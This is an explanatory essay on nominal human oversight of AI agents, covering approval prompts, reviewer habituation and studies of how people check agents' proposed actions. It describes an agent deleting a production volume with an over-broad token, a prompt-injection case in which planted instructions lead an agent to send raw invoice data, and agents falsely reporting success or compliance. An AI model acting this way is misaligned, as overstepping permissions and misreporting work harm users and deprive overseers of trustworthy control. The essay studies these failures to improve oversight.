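# Nominal human oversight: can trained reviewers check what an AI agent proposes to do?

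## What an approval step is and what a reviewer needs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out actions with software tools. It can run commands, edit files, send messages and buy things, and people cannot always undo what it has done. Many agents therefore have approval steps, where they stop and wait for a human reviewer to approve, change or refuse what they propose. An approval step protects people only if the reviewer can tell a sound proposal from a harmful one.

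### A request to delete old backups

Suppose that a small company's storage server is nearly full. An engineer gives an agent a goal: free up space before the weekend. The agent's language model turns the goal into a plan, the sequence of steps that the agent proposes before it begins. It will list the largest folders, pick out backup files more than ninety days old, delete them, and check how much room there is. Listing folders changes nothing, so the agent does that without asking. Then it comes to the deletion and composes a tool call, an instruction to another program in a fixed format. Here it is a line for the server's command shell:

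`find /srv/backups -name "*.tar.gz" -mtime +90 -delete`

The agent proposes a command that would delete every compressed archive in the backup folder that last changed more than ninety days ago. A box shows the command and two buttons, "Approve" and "Reject". The engineer sees that the command matches the plan and clicks "Approve". A moment later the agent reports that the disk has gone from 94% full to 61%.

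The engineer has missed how this company makes its backups. Twice a year a program copies everything, and every night in between it saves only what changed since the night before. Restoring yesterday's data requires the last full copy and every nightly file after it. It is now December, and the last full copy was made in July. The command deleted that copy and the summer's nightly files, so the ninety days of backup files still on the disk are not enough to restore the company's data. The July copy did appear in the folder listing in the agent's trace, the record of steps, tool calls and results that a person can open and read.

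The command was valid, it followed the plan, and the plan was a fair reading of the goal. Passi and Singh (2026) use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what someone asks of an agent and what the agent does. Their study for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that users delegate discretion as well as labour. Here, the engineer asked for space and left the agent to decide which files were dispensable.

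The example is invented, but a real incident at the software company PocketOS resembles it. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment and tried to fix it with an access token that had far broader permissions than its purpose required. With a single call and no confirmation step, the agent deleted a storage volume that held both live data and the backups. An approval step would have given somebody a chance to stop the call, but a reviewer shown only the volume's identifier might well have approved it, as the engineer in the example did.

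OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes the pause in four stages. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool; it returns the pending request with a saved state; the developer's application approves or rejects the request; and the run resumes from the saved state. Because the developer can store the state for later, the mechanism itself doesn't force a reviewer to hurry, but it also doesn't ensure that anyone judges the request. The guide's sample code, for an agent that cancels customer orders, prints the name of the tool that needs approval but not which order it would cancel, then approves the request on the next line. The code is a placeholder for demonstration, not advice, but it shows that an approval step can run correctly without anyone considering the request.

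### Where the person stands

The engineer approved one action. Other arrangements place the person's review at a different point, which changes what the person can miss. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers several of these arrangements as settings. In manual mode, the agent stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In plan mode, it explores, writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user accepts the plan. When accepting, the user can choose to review each edit or let an automated checker review the later actions. Choosing the checker allows, with one click, a series of actions that may happen without any person looking at them first.

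Approving a plan and approving an action therefore catch different mistakes. If the engineer had approved only a plan to delete backups older than ninety days, the exact command would not yet have existed, and a mistake in it, such as the wrong folder, would have gone through. Reviewing only the command has the opposite weakness, because the reviewer isn't given the reasons for choosing it.

People seem to treat plans and single actions differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This gap is consistent with users reading plans and clicking through commands, the explanation Anthropic leans toward, but doesn't establish it. Most single commands are probably harmless, and users often reject a plan just to ask for a revision.

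Watching a run means following the trace as it grows and stopping the agent when something looks wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, argues that close monitoring defeats the autonomy that made the agent worth using, while looser monitoring misses failures that become apparent only across many actions. The backup loss happened in a single action, too fast for someone watching to stop it.

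The remaining option is to check the finished work, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. Passi and Singh saw this in the laboratory, where researchers had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly as a proxy for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the benchmark's tolerance and counted as correct until the team went through the steps. The engineer's disk report has the same defect, since it is accurate but doesn't show whether the backups still work.

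In practice people combine these positions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents oversee them in four ways: setting limits before handing over a task, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its output afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Deleting backups would qualify on any of those grounds, so the engineer's approval step failed even though it was in the right place.

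### Knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention

Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when a pause button, approval prompt or progress report gives the appearance of supervision, but the reviewer lacks what they need to catch and stop a bad action. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, makes much the same distinction between "ceremonial" review, which is formal sign-off, and "substantive" review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning.

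The four conditions are adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they observed mostly provide for intervention and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. The engineer had an approve button throughout but could still have lacked any of the four conditions.

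**Knowledge.** The engineer may not know that this agent judges files by their dates and has no information about how backups depend on one another. Even thorough knowledge of the agent would not be enough, because someone also has to know that the company takes a full copy only twice a year. Passi and Singh describe the condition as knowledge of the system, but they also ask employers to identify the domain expertise that a review requires, and in this case that expertise would have saved the data.

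**Observation.** The box showed the command but not the files it would match. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and file systems, found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. Because these are reports of trouble, the figure does not give the share of all prompts that are uninformative. One report involved a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a person asked "allow this action?" also cannot see what authority they are lending. Showing more text does not always help. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and auditing the answer would have meant reading 90 messages, or 7,230 words.

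**Control.** Suppose the engineer is vaguely suspicious about the July file. The approval box offers no way to exclude that file or to move the files to cheaper storage first. Rejecting the request leaves the disk full on a Friday afternoon. Better tools exist. Claude Code, for instance, lets a user edit a proposed plan in a text editor before the agent continues. Control also depends on the reviewer's role in the organisation. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the person or institution that delegates a task from the operator who may approve actions on its behalf, and both from the people whom the actions affect. If a manager set the goal and the engineer only handles the prompts, the engineer may have a reject button but no authority to use it.

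**Timely intervention.** A decision has to come while it can still change the outcome. This deletion has no recycle bin, so a stop button is useless even one second after the click. Zhu and Cai observe that some prompts reach the person only after the choice that matters has been made. Here, the agent had already chosen in its plan to select files by age, so when the approval box appeared, the only thing left to review was a correctly written command.

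These conditions can help identify what is missing from a review, but they do not measure it. Passi and Singh derive them from earlier scholarship and illustrate them with cases from one laboratory. They do not test how many errors a reviewer catches with and without each condition, and words like "adequate" and "sufficient" leave the thresholds undefined. The conditions also place responsibility on employers, because a reviewer who is kept in the role without them becomes a "moral crumple zone", there to take the blame.

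### Is the task possible at all?

Doubts about this kind of job are older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) concluded that operators of chemical plants and similar processes who supervise automatic controls, instead of controlling the machinery themselves, have been given "an impossible task." Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If rules can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so no human can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear by what standard the operator should accept or reject those decisions.

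For the approval step, "impossible" seems too strong. An agent that waits for approval removes the time pressure, and Bainbridge herself thought people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Checking a proposal is also often easier than producing one. Someone who knows to look for the last full backup can find it in a list of files in under a minute.

Her point about skill applies better here. She argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback, and fades without them. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An engineer who once ran backups by hand would probably look for the July copy, but a successor who has only ever approved an agent's proposals may not know it exists. Passi and Singh add that a highly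 reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

### Three errors behind the same click

A reviewer who has everything on Passi and Singh's list can still approve a bad action. Three tendencies of human judgement matter most here, and writers on AI often fail to distinguish them.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The engineer makes the first error by deleting the July copy because the agent recommended it, and the second by assuming the agent would have warned of a problem if the files mattered.

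Anchoring occurs when the first value or option a person sees influences their later judgement. After reading "ninety days", the engineer may consider whether sixty or a hundred and twenty would be better, but never ask whether age is the right test.

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt when it is repeated and nearly always harmless. An engineer who sees the fortieth approval box of the afternoon may click before reading it.

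Habituation, anchoring and automation bias have different causes. Habituation comes from repeated prompts and can affect even someone who completely distrusts the agent. Anchoring doesn't require repetition or a machine, since a figure from a colleague would have the same effect. Automation bias depends on the advice coming from a machine and can occur on the first request. A remedy for one may therefore not help with the others. For example, fewer prompts would help an engineer who has stopped reading them, but not one who reads carefully and believes the agent.

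### What a reviewer has to be able to tell

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake at an approval step. An unsafe approval lets through an action that the reviewer should have refused, and a false refusal blocks an action that was fine. A reviewer who approves everything makes no false refusals but catches no bad actions. Review is useful only if the reviewer approves bad proposals less often than good ones, which cannot be determined from the overall refusal rate. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are bad. One reviewer refuses all ten bad requests and twenty harmless ones. Another refuses thirty at random and, on average, lets through 9.7 of the ten bad ones. Both refuse 3% of requests, the rate that Anthropic reports for single permissions.

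A harder test of an approval step is whether the reviewer can tell that a safe proposal is worse than an alternative. Suppose the agent had proposed to delete only the nightly files that came before the July copy. Approving this would have been safe, so it would have been neither an unsafe approval nor a false refusal. But moving all the old files to cheaper storage might have freed more space and kept the older history. An approve button doesn't prompt the reviewer to notice this, because the reviewer sees one option and has to imagine the rest. For a routine deletion, it seems fair to expect an approval step only to prevent disasters. That standard is harder to defend when the proposal is a plan for a month's work or a large sum of money, where a merely tolerable choice can waste a lot of time or money.

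The question is therefore whether a reviewer can tell a bad proposal from a good one, and whether they can also tell a good one from the best available.

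## Why attention falls when approvals repeat

A reviewer who doesn't read a request cannot judge it, however much they know about file systems or backups. Coding agents ask for approval so often that people can get into the habit of not reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who let everything through because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In its analysis, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of trouble, and 80 of the reports involved automatic approval.

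### How people learn to click without reading

Suppose the engineer with the full disk gets 200 requests a day. Reading them properly, at fifteen seconds each, takes fifty minutes. Glancing at each for two seconds takes less than seven. Almost every request is harmless, so the engineer nearly always makes the same decision either way, and reading carefully seems to have made no difference.

Feedback could correct this impression, but the engineer gets hardly any. The screen doesn't show when an approval was wrong. The company finds out about the July backup when somebody tries to restore from it, perhaps months later. By then the engineer has clicked "Approve" thousands more times without any visible harm.

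The two reading times come from an experiment reported in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings. The time people spent on a repeated message fell from about fifteen seconds to two after three exposures. That is too few for people to have learned that reading the message isn't worthwhile, so part of the decline is probably involuntary. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, describe a similar decline in the brain's response to a stimulus as the stimulus repeats.

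People also skip reading on purpose. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI and heard about both deliberate and unnoticed lapses. One user knew about the habit and called it a problem of discipline. Another thought they might not notice it happening on a busy day. Someone who has decided to skip the easy requests may still stop at an alarming one, which someone who no longer takes in the text will miss.

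Adding approval prompts can make review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Routine requests from the second program use up attention that the reviewer needs for a dangerous request, even though that program seems safer. The paper makes a modelling argument and tested no human reviewers, so it does not measure how quickly attention runs out in practice.

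### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

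The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check that uses a model to judge actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
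|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed most of the commands that the automated check missed, so they would have added little to it. They refused six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If they had done as well on these as they did overall, they would have refused about sixteen. Putting these testers behind the check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

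The testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would tiredness. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing depended on the tester's pace, the late group may contain more people who click fast.

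The decline accounts for only a small part of the missed commands. If all 1,053 testers had kept to the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still missed more than 870. Testers were already missing most of the commands near the start of the session. Some may have brought the habit of clicking from their ordinary work, while others may have seen no reason to care or may not have recognized a dangerous command.

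### How far the 13.6% can be trusted

The testers were not working in their own codebases. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read, and knows better which files matter, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. But the testers were paid and knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Anthropic has some evidence from real projects. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade them for harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and people may keep manual approval because their work is riskier.

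With more than a thousand testers, the average is accurate to within about two percentage points, but each tester saw only one seeded command, so we can't use it to judge individuals. The average would be the same if one tester in seven read everything and caught nearly every such command, or if every tester read about one prompt in seven. The difference matters to an employer choosing reviewers. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts.

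A more basic problem is that the vendor's record doesn't distinguish a tester who approves a command without reading it from one who reads the whole line, doesn't recognise the danger, and approves it anyway. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention declined, since testers wouldn't forget what a dangerous command looks like during a session. The early misses could have either cause. To tell which, the vendor would have had to track the testers' eyes or ask them afterwards what the prompt had said.

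Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. The figures come from the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, in which Anthropic also advertises that business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, and the choice of commands affects both rates. In an earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, compared with 11% of the seeded commands. Some of those 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people evidently do catch such actions.

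Anthropic conceded in the same post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment is best read as comparing the check with a typical person clicking through prompts. For that comparison, the gap of 75 percentage points is so large that accounting for the objections above is unlikely to reverse it. The developer Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, accepted that constant requests to click "OK" will not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check would still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have stopped attacks hidden in the material that agents read.

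### What the approval figures mean

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of single permission prompts, which means they approve 97%, up from 93% in its earlier post. An overall approval rate can't show whether users read the prompts, and neither can the rise, since the agent may have improved in the meantime.

The settings people choose are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Anthropic finds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow whole interpreters, such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. About 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Many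 actions therefore no longer need a person's approval.

Experienced users may have a better reason than impatience for approving actions automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps. Anthropic infers that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to handle a long coding task, but it doesn't protect against a single destructive command like the one that deleted the July backup.

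Many plan rejections may be only requests for a revision, which could partly explain why the 39% rejection rate for plans looks much healthier. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on users' reasons from a survey in August and September 2026, which asked 203 developers why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

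The survey answers are only loosely comparable to plan rejections, because the survey asked about interventions in general, and risky commands may come up less often than clumsy approaches. Still, the answers suggest that users reject many plans because they want the job done differently. If the engineer returns the backup plan and asks for a cutoff of 120 days instead of 90, that counts as a rejection, but the July copy is still on the list for deletion. The 39% figure is therefore good evidence that people read plans, but only weak evidence that they would catch a harmful one.

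### What developers say about their own reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all much alike. Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test.

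People probably overstate how careful they are in such surveys. In the same sample, 70.1% said that they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said that they read the requests carefully. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of sixteen participants reported reading prompts carefully, and thirteen used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is too small for the exact shares to mean much, but the second answer is a reason not to assume that a click is a considered choice. Salerno and colleagues make this argument about tools that learn from past approvals. If someone has approved the same kind of request fifty times out of fatigue, it would be a mistake for the tool to treat those approvals as a preference for automatic approval.

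One defence of approval prompts is that people save their attention for the requests that matter, and developers say they do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed also seem to check riskier requests more closely, but not much more. Asked about seven types of action, 36% said they often approve access to the internet or outside services without close review. The figure was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, but even there it was 21%.

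Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was almost the same, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Developers who review an agent's code carefully apparently don't take the same care with the commands it runs, even though a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could lead people both to hear more of these stories and to approve more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems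 also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative and the survey cannot establish causes, but the results count against the idea that people approve without close review because nobody has told them what can go wrong.

Interviews suggest that users replace reading with quick checks after the agent has finished. The seventeen experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most of them at Microsoft, rarely watched an agent while it worked. They spot-checked afterwards by "eyeballing" its output, its explanations or its summary of changes. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, for which a glance may often have been enough. The users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed tended to check only whether the result worked, and some did something else while the agent ran.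 One of them became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Visible failures like this give users feedback that approval prompts normally don't, but only after the mistake has happened.

### Amazon's objection and the review of finished code

Some companies have concluded that people should not approve individual actions at all. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, expects reviewers who face repeated requests to do a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this the normalization of deviance. The term goes beyond habituation in one person to describe how a shortcut that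 has caused no disaster becomes normal practice across a whole organisation.

Amazon's alternative is to give each agent its own identity in the activity logs and to hold whoever deployed it responsible for what it does. This may make people more careful about what they deploy, but it doesn't stop a bad action, so Amazon also restricts what each agent can do. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after AI-related failures in which Amazon lost orders, the company added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance. This is compatible with Brandwine's position, because he was talking about people who approve one action after another. A senior engineer who examines a finished change makes fewer decisions and has more information for each.

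Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied whether attention lasts in that slower kind of review. They followed 400 people who each reviewed ten or more code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

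Yu and colleagues think that habituation fits best, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because approving code takes fewer comments than requesting changes, however closely the reviewer has read it, and better code leaves less to comment on. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They did find that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date, which suggests that general improvement in the agents isn't the whole explanation. But experience would also predict approval if reviewers were sensibly learning which code to trust. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, these reviewers approved less than half the time, far below the 97% approval rate among people approving single commands.

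## What an approval request leaves out

A reviewer can read every word of a request and still approve a harmful action if the facts that make it harmful lie in steps the agent took earlier and the screen doesn't show them.

### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) works through such a case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Midway through the task, the agent reads planted instructions in a vendor's note, follows them, and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

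Everything in the request looks right. The agent may use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put into it several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which a step that is permitted on its own completes something the user had ruled out. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the request alone.

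Opening the attachment would have exposed this mistake, but it wouldn't expose every mistake. Suppose the user had told the agent to leave one disputed supplier out of the totals, and the agent had included it. The totals in the file would look plausible, and the reviewer would have to know which invoices had gone into them to notice the error. Software practitioners seem to lack this kind of knowledge. Salerno and colleagues found that they understand an agent mainly through the outputs and changes they can see, and are much less sure how it uses data out of view.

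### A record that the agent doesn't write

Hossain and colleagues propose an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four design principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The screen names the tool, file and recipient, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review.
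- **Compose the consequence.** A short statement above the buttons explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would transfer it to the auditor.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and the screen shows missing evidence as missing.

The statement doesn't call the transfer a violation. The reviewer still has to compare it with "summary totals only" and decide.

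The facts on the screen come from a recorder that captures the agent's actual tool calls, with their arguments and effects. A second component tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a file *z′* after reading inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

*L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)*

Here *L(z)* is the set of sources from which *z* descends. The file `report.csv` therefore counts as a descendant of the raw rows, whatever the agent calls it. A file containing only totals would descend from the same rows, so ancestry alone can't distinguish the two. The system also has to check what the agent did to the rows. It then classes the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

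Neither component reads the agent's own account of its work. An agent that has followed planted instructions may describe the file as the totals the user asked for, and an agent that hasn't been attacked can be just as wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected reports of file damage. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a design with a similar precaution, in which a separate program writes the confirmation message. The user's approval covers one execution of exactly the action described, and any change requires a new approval.

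### What eighty reviewers did with the evidence

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Every participant judged twelve requests, six harmful and six harmless, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
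|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Action-grounded prompt | The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's instruction and every event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

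Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the chronological log, and by a further 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. The log and the ledger contain identical facts, so the second difference measures the effect of organising them better. Adjusted for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, that difference was −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger may therefore prevent many unsafe approvals, have no effect, or even do slight harm. Hossain and colleagues give no interval for the gain from information, but one of the same width would be well away from zero.

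The study doesn't show which information helped, because the log added the user's instruction and the history of events at the same time. The two simpler prompts didn't display what the user had forbidden. People who review their own agents may remember what they asked for, so they might gain less from the log than these volunteers did. Quoting the instruction is also much easier than tracking where every file came from, so it would be useful to know how much that would help on its own.

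Reviewers took longer with the added evidence. At the reviewers' pace, an engineer who gets 200 requests a day would spend about 54 minutes on them with the conventional prompt, more than two hours with the log, and about an hour and fifty minutes with the ledger. Reviewers also refused slightly more harmless requests, approving 110 of 120 with the conventional prompt and 103 with the ledger. The extra time and refusals seem acceptable for a few consequential actions but not for every shell command.

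The ledger didn't help where it was most needed, in violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger, though thirty decisions are too few to rule out a benefit. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed to explain a chain through several intermediate files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Across twelve-step workflows overall, the ledger did better, with 13 unsafe approvals out of 60 against 20 for the log. Missing information can't explain all the remaining errors, since participants using the ledger also approved 7 of 40 local violations, where the problem was visible in the request itself.

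Half the requests in the study were harmful, far more than a reviewer would see in ordinary work. The ledger's statements were also always correct, while a real ledger would sometimes be wrong. In a separate test on 120 scripted violations, the monitoring system behind the ledger detected 107, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations when it had a complete record of events, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. If the system misses a violation, the statement omits the fact that matters, and the reviewer may trust it more than a bare prompt. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk of automation bias and call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

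### How far an agent's report matches its work

Without such a record, a reviewer who gets a request late in a long task often has to rely on the agent's own account of the earlier steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report scored 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, at reconstructing the types of action in the log.

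These figures are less bad than they sound. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action. A truthful statement that the agent had edited twelve files would therefore count as mentioning one edit. The reconstruction score is low for a similar reason, since a short report can't list every action, and nobody would want one as long as the log. A report should be judged by whether the few things it includes are true and are the ones the reader needs.

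On this point, their comparison with the agents' plans is more informative. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appears in the same order in the plan, *C(R,P)*, and in the log, *C(R,L)*, and subtracted:

*Rep = C(R,P) − C(R,L)*

If a report implies four steps, and all four appear in the plan but only two in the log, the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to what the agent said it would do than to what it did. Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to match the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). Some of this correlation may come from the method, because the measure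 of departure uses the same plan and log. However, the correlation barely changed after Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the sequences.

This pattern is bad for reviewers, who most need an accurate report when the agent has changed course. In the invoice case, the report could describe the planned totals when the file holds raw rows. However, the measure is too coarse to detect this, because writing totals and writing rows both count as "write".

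Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, but its verdicts matched a human coder's on only 56% of 99 claims and were too lenient towards the agents, so they rightly draw no conclusion from its overall figure. The claims they checked by hand still provide useful examples, such as a report that stated "All tests pass" after a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

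*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of how often such claims occur. One author checked 435 randomly sampled reports, also from SWE-chat, against the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. A separate set contained 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

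Many of these reports contained real evidence. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the health check had passed on the previous version of the software. A reviewer who asked for proof would have received a genuine result. As with `report.csv`, each fact looks fine by itself, and the error is in how the facts relate, such as which version the check covered or which data went into the file.

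Agents also report that they have kept to a user's restriction when they haven't. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identified 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of them, the agent reported something inaccurately. In over a quarter of those, it had also violated an explicit constraint, typically while reporting that it had complied. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of these episodes fell, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose. The data cover only problems developers noticed and complained about, so they can't show how many false reports people accepted.

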